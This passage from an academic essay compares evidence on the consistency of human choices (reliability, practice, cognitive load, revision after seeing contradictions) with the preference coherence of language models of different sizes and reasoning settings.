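Correlating consistency with ability assumes that some people are reliably more consistent than others. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (2022), using eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. They calculated reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is good.

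No data set reached a reliability of 0.75. When people repeated a 40-choice task, the reliability of the usual consistency score was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on how the screen presented the options. Over five months it was 0.51, so whatever the score measures seems to last. In the Dutch data of Choi and colleagues, comparing the two halves of each person's choices gave 0.50. A different index, which counts how many choices would have to be removed to make the rest consistent, gave only 0.16.

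Nitsch and colleagues think reliability is low mainly because people differ too little, not because the measurements are very noisy. If the random noise in scores and people's lasting levels of consistency both have a standard deviation of 0.03, reliability is 0.5. If the lasting levels instead have a standard deviation of 0.09, reliability rises to 0.9 with the same noise. Most participants in the eight data sets were highly consistent, so their scores could not differ much. This explanation fits the Dutch data less well, since consistency there varied widely and each half contained only about 12 choices, few enough for noise to matter.

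Nitsch and colleagues also let 97 people revise some of their choices. Consistency didn't improve, although it should have if the contradictions were slips that people could recognise. But an earlier experiment by other researchers had found an improvement, and Nitsch and colleagues accept that the layout of the screen may explain the different results.

Unreliable scores weaken correlations, but we can estimate by how much. If half of the 25 choices in the Dutch data have a reliability of 0.50, all 25 should have a reliability of about 0.67. Willadsen and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.81 for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Dividing the observed correlation of .193 by √(0.67 × 0.81) gives about .26. With perfect measurements, the relation between consistency and reflection would therefore be stronger, but still modest.

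People who are consistent in one setting may not be consistent in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, invited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to make 22 choices like those in the Dutch experiment. They then tested the same people's meat and vegetable purchases over two years against GARP. Average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but individuals' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

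A second experiment with 302 customers found more agreement between tasks that used similar screens. Consistency in dividing money between risky accounts correlated at .41 with consistency in dividing it between oneself and a stranger, and at .31 with consistency in choosing food. Some of this agreement may come from habits that carry over between tasks, such as picking an option near the middle of the screen. In the shop, correlations in consistency between different foods or different years were all below .2.

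Supermarket purchases are a poor test of decision-making ability because preferences change with the season. Chen and colleagues found that customers shifted from meat towards vegetables in spring, and a shopper whose tastes change this way can violate GARP without making a mistake. Choi and colleagues provide better evidence against a single general ability. They compared participants' consistency scores with a measure of random choice from an earlier risk experiment. Among the 624 people who took part in both experiments, the correlation was only .178, although both involved gambles with money.

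### Correct answers and consistent rankings

A syllogism has a correct answer, and people who reason better are more likely to find it. Transitivity doesn't require any particular choice between crisps and juice, only that a person's choices be consistent with each other. Cognitive ability might therefore predict how well people solve syllogisms but not how transitive their choices are.

The 22 choices in Chen and colleagues' first experiment can be scored both for consistency and for a particular mistake. Each account was equally likely to pay out and the cheaper one offered more for the same money, so putting more points in the more expensive account was a mistake whatever one's attitude to risk. Customers who solved more visual patterns were significantly better at avoiding this mistake. They were not significantly more consistent by the ordinary GARP score, which doesn't penalize the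 mistake if a person makes it consistently. The estimated effect on that score was positive but only about a quarter as large. Education made no significant difference to the ordinary score either, unlike in the Netherlands.

A comparison across studies suggests the same thing, though less firmly. After correction for measurement error, general intelligence correlates at .54 with the reasoning tasks that Burgoyne and colleagues used. The corrected correlation between consistency and cognitive reflection in the Dutch data is about half that. The two studies measured ability differently and drew on different populations, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

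Even the GARP studies don't isolate transitivity. When a budget covers only two goods, every violation includes at least one pair of choices that contradict each other directly, as in the example of the red and blue accounts. The score therefore mostly measures whether people reverse themselves between budgets. It doesn't show whether someone who prefers a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to a ticket also prefers the parrot to the ticket. The questions about tokens now or later come closer to testing for a cycle among three options. Their results are clearly related to ability, though ability explains little of the difference between individuals.

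Reasoning about transitivity is another separate skill. Developmental psychologists test it by asking children questions such as "If Ted is older than Bill and Bill is older than Jim, who is older, Ted or Jim?" Harbaugh and colleagues report that children generally learn to answer these questions between the ages of 7 and 9, and suggest that a child who can't yet answer them might still choose without contradictions. A child who wants as much juice as possible would pass their choice test without reasoning from one choice to another.

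The evidence linking cognitive ability to expected-utility consistency is even weaker. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so someone who maximizes expected utility and prefers the $3,000 option in the first should also prefer it in the second. Stanovich and West list certainty effects of this kind among the biases that cognitive ability did not predict.

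## Experiments that change how the same person chooses

A correlation between ability and consistency doesn't show whether an inconsistent person could have chosen consistently. Experimenters can learn more by changing the conditions under which the same person chooses. They can give people practice, occupy part of their working memory, or explain the rule they have broken and let them choose again.

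### The same menus five times

In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) gave 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus five times. Each menu listed two, three or four lotteries, such as a 60 per cent chance of £10, a 30 per cent chance of £20 and a 10 per cent chance of nothing. Participants could decline to choose from a menu, but they paid a fee of 50 pence or cents if that menu was later selected for payment. They received no feedback until the end, when the experimenters paid out one of each person's 75 choices. The menus appeared in the same order in the first and last rounds, so those two rounds are directly comparable.

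| | First 15 choices | Last 15 choices |
|---|---|---|
| People whose choices all fit one ranking | 34% | 57.5% |
| People whose choices also fit expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| People who violated transitivity at least once | 25% | 12% |
| People who violated independence | 32% | 25% |
| Average time per choice | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

All these changes are statistically significant except the fall in violations of independence (p = 0.06). Remembering earlier answers doesn't explain the improvement, because people who repeated their answers would have repeated the contradictions too. Of three earlier, smaller experiments that Dohmen and Gerasimou discuss, only one found a similar improvement without feedback.

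Many of the people who became consistent evidently had a latent capacity in the first round, since nobody taught them anything between rounds. But, as Dohmen and Gerasimou acknowledge, they may have been discovering their preferences or constructing them. They may also have adopted a shortcut. Anyone who always took the lottery with the smallest chance of paying nothing, and broke ties by choosing the largest prize, would have passed every test in the table.

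Dohmen and Gerasimou also analysed all five rounds together. The choices of 80 people fitted a single ranking, but for 46 of them this was true only if changes of mind counted as indifference. A quarter of the participants violated transitivity in the first round, but nobody repeated the same cycle of strict preferences in every round. Their cycles look more like slips or unsettled preferences than fixed circular preferences.

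Practice didn't make people more willing to choose. In every round, 15 or 16 per cent of them declined at least one menu, and 20 people always declined the same pair, which had awkward probabilities such as 62.5 per cent. Dohmen and Gerasimou cite three studies in which people chose more consistently when they were free to decline. Forced choices may therefore be inconsistent partly because people can't compare the options.

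### Who learns from practice

After making their choices, the participants took a 16-question test of cognitive ability. Higher scorers were slightly more consistent over the whole experiment. The correlation between the test score and the number of choices that didn't fit a ranking was −.12, and −.17 for the verbal reasoning questions alone.

Ability was also related to learning. Of the 195 people who weren't consistent from the start or throughout, 78 made fully consistent choices in the last round. They had answered 63 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 58 per cent for the 117 who hadn't become consistent, a gap of less than one question out of 16. Dohmen and Gerasimou call this analysis exploratory, and the difference (p = 0.036) wouldn't be significant after correcting for the eight combinations of questions they compared. The equivalent difference for expected utility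 wasn't significant.

Luck could produce part of the gap. A round counts as consistent only if all 15 choices fit together, so a careful person who slips once in the first round will probably seem to have learned by the second, while a careless person will probably fail both times. But luck alone should have moved about as many people from consistent to inconsistent as the other way, and at most 14 people became inconsistent.

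If the difference in ability is real, it makes it harder to tell a hidden capacity from a missing one. Two people may violate transitivity equally often at first, and 60 choices later only the more able one may have stopped. Both could have a latent capacity but need different amounts of practice to use it. The number of consistent people was still rising in the fifth round, from 161 to 177, so some of the 117 might have become consistent in later rounds. Even if ability correlates with consistency on a first attempt, many of the less able people could therefore still have a latent capacity.

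### Choosing while remembering eight digits

If people choose inconsistently because they are short of working memory, occupying some of it should make their choices less consistent. Drichoutis and Nayga tested this in two experiments in *Economic Rationality under Cognitive Load* (2020). Their 2017 working paper describes an experiment with 178 students in Athens. Before each task, the students saw a number for four seconds, and after the task they had ten seconds to type it from memory. A randomly chosen half had to remember eight digits and the other half only one. They could earn €9 for a correct answer.

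The students' main task was to divide points between two accounts on 60 budgets, as in the Dutch experiment. They also did sums. The budget task is a demanding test of GARP. When Drichoutis and Nayga simulated 50,000 people choosing at random, only two scored above 0.95 on the usual consistency index.

Remembering eight digits impaired performance on the harder reasoning tasks but had no effect on any measure of GARP consistency. The samples were large enough to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a small effect. The load also didn't change students' attitudes to risk or make them more likely to choose an allocation that was plainly worse than another.

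Drichoutis and Nayga describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. Researchers tested morning people and evening people at either their preferred time of day or the wrong one. Those tested at the wrong time reported being sleepier, but their choices satisfied GARP as well as the other group's did.

These results count against the idea that people violate GARP because they run out of working memory. They fit the weak correlations between people's ability and their GARP consistency, and suggest that consistent choice depends less on working memory than arithmetic does. One reason may be that the budget stays on the screen. A student who likes to put slightly more points in the cheaper account can do so each time without remembering earlier choices or calculating much.

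Holding eight digits in memory can't undo what a student has already learned, but a lasting shortage of working memory could still matter, because it might prevent someone from developing a settled way of making trade-offs. The experiment reduces the mental resources available for a choice, which is roughly the reverse of switching on reasoning mode in a language model. A person may have enough resources for a familiar kind of choice and still benefit from more on a harder one.

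The effects of load also depend on the task. Dominiak and Duersch (2024) found that it changed people's choices when outcomes were risky, though they still preferred more money to less. But choices can change and remain coherent, for example if people become more cautious, as they did under load in several of the experiments that Drichoutis and Nayga review.

### People who reject the rule

Someone may also break a rule of rational choice because they disagree with it. The best-known example is a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which we can describe with 100 lottery tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $1 million whichever ticket you draw. The other pays $1 million on 89 tickets, $5 million on ten and nothing on the last. The second choice is the same except that those 89 tickets pay nothing under either option, so you choose between 11 tickets that pay $1 million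 and ten that pay $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. This violates the independence axiom, under which an outcome common to both options shouldn't affect the choice between them. Defenders of the axiom argue that the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option you take, so only the other 11 matter, and those are identical in the two choices. Critics reply that the 89 tickets matter in the first choice because they make the million certain. They argue that drawing the one losing ticket after turning down a certain million would be far worse than losing a gamble you would probably have lost anyway.

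Leonard Savage, the statistician whose theory includes a version of the axiom, gave the usual pair of answers. He then reversed one of them and said he had corrected an error. Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would do the same. They showed people arguments for and against the axiom and let them choose again, but on the whole they didn't move towards it.

Stanovich and West (1999) extended this method to other problems. They reasoned that if people break a rule because they misunderstand it, explaining both sides should move them towards the normative response. This happened on several problems but not on others.

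A person who understands the independence axiom and still violates it hasn't made a careless error and doesn't lack the capacity to follow it. Repeating the question won't distinguish this person from someone with a computational limitation, because both may give the same answer every time. The experimenter has to explain the axiom and see whether the person wants to follow it.

### What people do when they see the contradiction

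In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. The participants had not yet seen any lotteries, so coloured circles stood for them. If participants accepted transitivity, for example, and chose A over B and B over C, the computer would choose A over C for them. If they rejected it, they would make that choice themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would choose C over A, to check whether people would accept any rule.

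On average, about 85 per cent of participants accepted each standard rule, and about 10 per cent accepted its opposite. Participants then made choices that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because earlier participants had often broken the rules when making them. Wanting to follow a rule evidently didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

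Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or leave everything as it was. The table includes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that if you pick an option from a set of three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. The rows don't add up to 100 per cent because some people both dropped the rule and changed their choices, or made changes that still broke the rule.

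| Rule | Number of violations | Left everything as it was | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 23% | 50% | 0% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |

When people had violated transitivity, they changed their choices to fit the rule in two-thirds of cases, and nobody simply changed their choices to fit its opposite. Most of the violations were therefore mistakes by people's own standards, and people could correct them once they saw them. This is good evidence of a latent capacity for transitive choice, though the numbers are small.

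By contrast, people changed their choices to fit independence only a third of the time, not much more often than they did for its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of cases and to fit its opposite just as often. Some participants may have gone along with whichever rule was on the screen.

The online participants also answered ten questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence 36 per cent of the time and dropped the rule 17 per cent of the time, compared with 27 and 30 per cent for people with above-average scores. Some high scorers probably reject the rule, because if violations were only reasoning errors, we would expect better reasoners to be more willing to correct them. Lower scorers may have accepted the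 rule too readily, although Nielsen and Rehbeck found no similar link between test scores and the opposite rule.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and repeated the experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 new participants. They found that people want to follow all the rules but regard breaking them as a mistake only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out. So a person who keeps a choice that violates independence may be rejecting the rule or may not have understood the explanation. Tiredness may also play a part, because people left contradictions alone somewhat more often at their last opportunity to revise than at their first (40 against 31 per cent), though this difference could be due to chance.

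*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says the two main ways of running such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching". Revisions can therefore overstate how much people agree with a rule. A stricter test would have people explain the rule in their own words, then apply it to a new example, before asking whether they accept it.

If abler people are no more likely to satisfy independence, an axiom of expected-utility theory, some of them may understand it and reject it. That explanation is much less plausible for violations of transitivity, because most people want to remove cycles from their preferences.

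### Using response times to find real cycles

People might want transitive preferences and still have cyclic ones. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) presents a way to distinguish cyclic preferences from noise by how long people take to choose. The method relies on the well-established findings that people choose more reliably and faster when they strongly prefer one option. If a cycle came from noise, at least one of its choices should usually be slow, because noise is most likely to reverse a preference when the person is close to indifferent.

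The method has four steps:

1. Ask about each pair many times, and record each choice and how long it took.
2. For a pair x and y, count how many times the person had chosen x and how many times y within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every possible time limit.
3. If x is ahead or level at every limit, and ahead at some, conclude that the person prefers x. If the lead changes hands, draw no conclusion.
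4. Take sets of options in which every comparison has a conclusion, and check whether those preferences form a cycle.

Suppose someone picks the parrot over the bicycle 12 times out of 20. If five of the choices made within a second were for the parrot and two for the bicycle, and the parrot stays ahead at every longer time limit, the method supports the conclusion that the person prefers the parrot. If most of the quickest choices were for the bicycle, the method supports no conclusion, even though the person chose the parrot more often overall.

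To see why this works, let S be how strongly the person favours x over y on a particular occasion, with negative values favouring y. S varies from one occasion to the next, and its average, v(x, y), is the underlying preference. The person picks x when S is above zero, and chooses faster the further S is from zero. Choices made within a given time are therefore those in which S lies beyond some distance s from zero, in either direction. The average of S can be written as

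v(x, y) = ∫₀^∞ [P(S > s) − P(S < −s)] ds.

If x isn't behind at any time limit, the expression in brackets is never negative, so v(x, y) can't be negative either. The noise can have any shape and can differ between pairs, as long as it averages zero. v(x, y) doesn't have to be the difference between two utilities, so the method can detect a cycle if there is one.

The method also keeps us from mistaking a mixture of rankings for a cycle. The student who offered her adviser a choice of meeting places preferred the alumni centre to the library on two days out of three, but only by one place in her ranking. On the third day she preferred the library by two places. If a larger gap in rank means a stronger preference, she should choose most quickly on the day she prefers the library. Within short time limits, she would then choose the library more often than the alumni centre, so we could draw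 no conclusion from the method.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments on choices between simple gambles:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 |
| Times each person saw each pair | 48 | 20 |
| Comparisons with a conclusion | 57% | 77% |
| Sets of options in which every comparison has a conclusion | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those sets that form a cycle | 19% | 14% |
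| Share of all cycles in majority choices that the method confirms | 19% | 40% |

These percentages are averages across people, who varied widely. In the second experiment, the share of sets that formed a cycle ranged from zero to 50 per cent. The method can't show whether the unconfirmed cycles came from noise or from cyclic preferences.

One participant in the second experiment preferred a 41 per cent chance of $400 to a 38 per cent chance of $425, and preferred the 38 per cent chance of $425 to a 35 per cent chance of $450. But the same person preferred the 35 per cent chance of $450 to the 41 per cent chance of $400. The method confirmed all three preferences. Typically, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, but chose the larger prize when they compared the two ends of the series.

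Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which I think is too strong. Their proof assumes that we know the true frequencies and response times, but an experiment only estimates them. Someone with no preference between two options has about a one in four chance of picking a given one at least 12 times out of 20, so some of the confirmed cycles could be due to chance, especially in the second experiment. The original researchers also designed both experiments to study violations of transitivity, so the shares probably overstate how common cycles are in ordinary choices.

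Even a confirmed cycle doesn't show that the person can't choose transitively. The participant with the three gambles may have compared them systematically without noticing that the choices formed a cycle. Showing the three choices side by side, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, would reveal whether the participant wanted to change one, and repeating the gambles afterwards would show whether any correction lasted.

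## Whether the human findings carry over to models

People who score higher on tests of cognitive ability give more normative responses on most reasoning tasks, and their choices are slightly more consistent. Models with higher general test scores also tend to choose more consistently. Practice increased the number of people whose choices between lotteries fit a single ranking, and written reasoning had a similar effect on several models. Most people who broke transitivity corrected their choices once they saw the contradiction. If small models resemble these people, the models probably have a latent capacity for coherent preference and need better conditions to use it.

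The resemblance between models and people may be superficial. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that language models match or exceed human scores on some tests of grammar while processing language in strikingly different ways. Their ability is still real. As Millière and Rathkopf argue, a network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different method. But the difference makes the reasons people fail weaker evidence about why models fail.

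### Errors that recur

Psychologists count an error as a computational limitation if it recurs when a person repeats the task. Whether a model's error recurs depends partly on the temperature. If a model slightly favours the wrong letter, its answer varies at temperature 1, so the error looks like a lapse. At temperature 0 it gives the same wrong answer every time, so the psychologists' rule would count this error, and nearly every other, as a limitation.

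A person who is retested may be tired or may have forgotten their first answer, whereas an algorithm can repeat a task many times without fatigue, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out. For a model, the closest equivalent to retesting a person is to vary the wording and the order of the options. An error that persists across those changes is systematic, but it needn't come from a lasting shortage of resources. For example, reasoning mode removed some systematic errors in choices between gambles without any change to the weights.

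Some of these errors are like a person failing to multiply 47 by 68 without paper, because a single pass through the network doesn't provide enough computation. In other cases, the model might have been able to choose well in a single pass but didn't. Those cases need a third category, which we can call stable non-use, where a failure recurs under the same conditions even though the chooser has the ability and enough resources to apply it.

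When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two". Most of them know that the story is about Noah, and the question requires no calculation. *Deflating Deflationism* notes that early or smaller language models often gave the same answer.

Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 variations on the bat-and-ball problem, which has the same form as the coat-and-chair question. In one, a building has 340 dogs and cats, with 300 more dogs than cats, and the question is how many cats there are. The tempting answer is 40 and the correct one is 20. Participants answered each question twice, first within five seconds while remembering a visual pattern, and then with as much time as they wanted. Thirty-eight of them gave mostly wrong answers throughout, even with unlimited time. Participants averaged 99 per cent on control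 questions without the words "more than", so inattention doesn't explain the errors.

Under the retest rule, these 38 people count as having a computational limitation, which is hard to believe because the problems need only school algebra. Another ten people began with wrong answers, found the solution within the first 20 problems and were mostly right from then on. Once they had answered one problem correctly after deliberation, their hurried answers usually became correct too. A shortage of memory or processing power wouldn't disappear between one question and the next, so these ten had probably been failing to use an ability they already had.

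The other 38 are harder to classify. *You're wrong!* (Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys, 2020) found that telling people whether their answers were correct had no significant effect on average beyond that of repetition, though a few individuals improved. *Boosting debiasing* reports that a short explanation of the solution often works better, but that some people stay biased even then. An explanation may also teach people a method they didn't have, so improvement after one is weaker evidence than improvement without one that they already had the method and weren't using it.

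Raoelison and De Neys's two answers resemble switching a model's reasoning off and on, except that unlimited time only allows people to think, and most of the participants gained little from it. Reasoning mode gives a model room to write and also makes it write. It can therefore remove both a shortage of computation and a failure to engage, so we can't tell from an improvement which of them caused the error.

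To isolate non-use, an experimenter has to help the model without giving it extra steps before it chooses. Ge and colleagues may have done this by asking for a one-sentence explanation, if the models gave their letter before explaining. The improvement that followed is the best evidence of stable non-use in the studies of models, but it is weaker than the evidence from the ten people who solved the problem.

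The findings about practice are harder to apply to models. The ten people learned from one problem and applied the lesson to the next. A model that answers each question in a separate conversation can't do that, because its weights stay fixed and it has no record of its earlier choices. To copy the human practice experiments, researchers would have to keep the earlier questions and answers in the text the model reads.

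### Whether a model's errors go together

People who make errors on one reasoning task are more likely to make them on others, which suggests that the errors aren't just momentary lapses that everyone is equally likely to have. We can check whether models' errors are similarly correlated across topics and across the axioms of rational choice.

Models' errors cluster by topic. GPT-5.4 Standard, for example, was far more coherent about life and species than about religion, though few ladders of outcomes covered either. The simplest kind of lapse, which occurs at a constant rate, is unlikely to explain such a gap. Random noise could, because it causes more errors when options are close in value, and options may be closer in some topics than in others. In a random utility model, the worse option is chosen about 2 per cent of the time if the gap in average value is twice the noise, and 31 per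 cent if the gap is half the noise.

Models' errors are also somewhat correlated across axioms. Among the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, cycles, indecision and departures from expected utility all decline as MMLU scores rise. This is weak evidence against random error, because models may differ in how much random error they make. If each model follows a ranking on every answer with its own probability p, two answers to the same question disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the cycle rate of p(1 − p). Across such models, the two measures would be perfectly correlated even though every error was random. The careless students in the earlier calculation create the same problem for the human data.

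Random error can't explain everything, however. If larger models differed only in making fewer random errors, every measure of coherence should improve with size, but larger models' discounting of future money moved further from the exponential standard. Some inconsistencies also depend on the form of the question. In the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues studied, reversing the order of the options usually changed the ranking or the cycles. An error that recurs in one order and disappears in the other is neither random nor good evidence of a missing capacity.

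### SAT scores and MMLU scores

The human studies often measure ability with the SAT, and the model studies with MMLU. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single test gives a reasonable estimate of a person's general ability. It is less certain that a single test does so for a model. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) shows that a model with a higher score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, won't necessarily rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer.

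The sizes of the correlations in students and models aren't comparable. University students have a fairly narrow range of ability, while the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. A wider range produces a stronger correlation even if the relation is the same. The students' SAT scores correlated at .47 with their performance on syllogisms. If that relation is a straight line with constant scatter, the correlation would be about .73 in a group whose SAT scores were twice as spread out, and .85 if they were three times as spread out. The correlation of −.676 between models' MMLU scores and their errors on implicit lotteries therefore doesn't mean that ability matters more in models than in people.

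Hundreds of students also provide more information than a few dozen models. If the correlation of −.676 came from 23 independent models, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −.85 to −.37. But many of the models belong to the same families and share training data and methods. If they provide only as much information as, say, eight independent models (the true number is unknown), the interval runs from about −.94 to .05, which includes zero.

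Even a precise correlation across models wouldn't show what would happen if we enlarged one of them. To make a larger model, developers usually train a new network, often on different data and with newer methods, rather than just add parameters to a finished one. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) treats a similar correlation with suitable caution. It found that the better a model's command of a language, the less diverse its writing in that language, but it doesn't claim that improving a model's command would cause the loss of diversity. Similarly, we can't assume that a larger version of a particular small model would form fewer cycles, though that may be likely.

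Correlations between people have the same weakness. Fast typists generally make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up makes more. Similarly, more able people are slightly more consistent, but occupying people's working memory in one experiment did not affect how consistently they chose from budgets. Raising a person's ability might not make them more consistent, or it might do so over several years by changing what they learn.

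### Fair conditions for people and models

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argues that researchers should allow for the different constraints on people and machines before they conclude that one lacks an ability the other has. Psychologists already do this with infants, whose poor control of their hands can hide what they know. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface.

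Firestone's examples come mostly from image recognition. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which no person would do unprompted. But these networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to pick from a few of those labels, they picked the same label as the network more often than chance.

Studies have found that people choose more consistently when they are free to decline, so it would be unfair to compare those choices with a model's forced choices, such as between a parrot and a bicycle. People also remember some of their earlier answers and can try to stay consistent with them. To match the conditions, researchers could require both people and models to choose, and either show the model its earlier choices or space out the questions for people so that they forget theirs.

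A fair test sometimes needs different options for different choosers. Firestone points out that researchers study reward with water or cocaine in rodents, stickers or toys in children, and money in adults. A rat that chose inconsistently between banknotes could still have coherent preferences about food, and a kayak may mean as little to a language model as a banknote does to a rat. Choices between tasks that the model then has to carry out seem more suitable. Weaker models still formed more preference cycles on the Quora-style questions that Wang and colleagues used, so unsuitable options can't account for the whole trend.

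One of Firestone's examples is less convincing as a case of hidden ability. Image-recognition networks tended to call a cat with an elephant's skin texture an elephant, until researchers trained them on images in which only shape identified the object. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along but didn't until their environment encouraged it. But the training changed the weights, so the experiment shows that this type of network can learn to use shape, not that the original networks already could. Similarly, a small model trained to choose consistently may have gained that ability from the training.

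Fair testing can also confirm a difference. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million. The networks and the people chose between the same two answers, and the images didn't favour human eyesight in any obvious way. Firestone reasonably takes this as evidence of a real gap in those networks. Extending that conclusion to every network of a similar design is risky. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for visual reasoning, contrary to earlier suggestions.

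The human standard needs checking too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds or machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Only about a third of Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants chose consistently throughout the first round. A small model that fails a test of consistency doesn't match the theory, but it may have done no worse than most people.

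### What counts as the chooser

Psychologists rarely have to ask whose ability they are testing, because a person who works out a sum on paper is still the same person. With a language model, whatever is making the choices could be the network's weights, the weights in a particular reasoning setting, or a persona (a character that the prompt or training leads the model to play).

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, discuss a related choice between studying a bare model and studying the wider system around it. A system may have an ability that its model lacks. They describe models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi but played reasonably once the system added explicit reasoning and checking. They also cite the view that a notebook counts as part of a person's thinking if the person consults it reliably. By the same standard, written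 reasoning would be part of a chooser that always reasons before it answers, but not of one that usually has to answer at once.

Personas complicate this further. Suppose the same network can answer as three characters, each with a transitive ranking:

- a child, who ranks the parrot first, then the bicycle, then the ticket
- a commuter, who ranks the bicycle first, then the ticket, then the parrot
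- a music fan, who ranks the ticket first, then the parrot, then the bicycle

If the network answers each question as one of these personas, chosen at random, its majority choices form a cycle, like those of the student choosing meeting places. Its individual answers form a cycle 33 per cent of the time, more often than coin tosses would. If it answers as the child 90 per cent of the time and as each of the others 5 per cent, the rate falls to about 9 per cent. Larger models might therefore form fewer cycles partly because they keep to one persona more consistently, even if no persona's preferences become more coherent. To test this, an experimenter could assign the same persona in every question and see how much of the difference in cycle rates between small and large models remains.

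The verdict on a small model's capacity therefore depends on which chooser we mean:

| Chooser | Cycles disappear when reasoning is on | Cycles disappear when the prompt fixes one persona |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The capacity was latent | The weights can apply several rankings but don't settle on one |
| The weights with reasoning off | The capacity is missing in this setting | The capacity is present but needs a suitable prompt |
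| One persona | The persona is coherent only when the model reasons | The persona was coherent throughout |

To find out whether a small network is large enough to support coherent preferences, we should treat the weights as the chooser, and letting the model reason in writing is a legitimate way to test them. A company that plans to use the model with reasoning off needs to know whether the model's preferences are coherent in that setting, because a capacity that appears only when the model can write first would be of little use to it.
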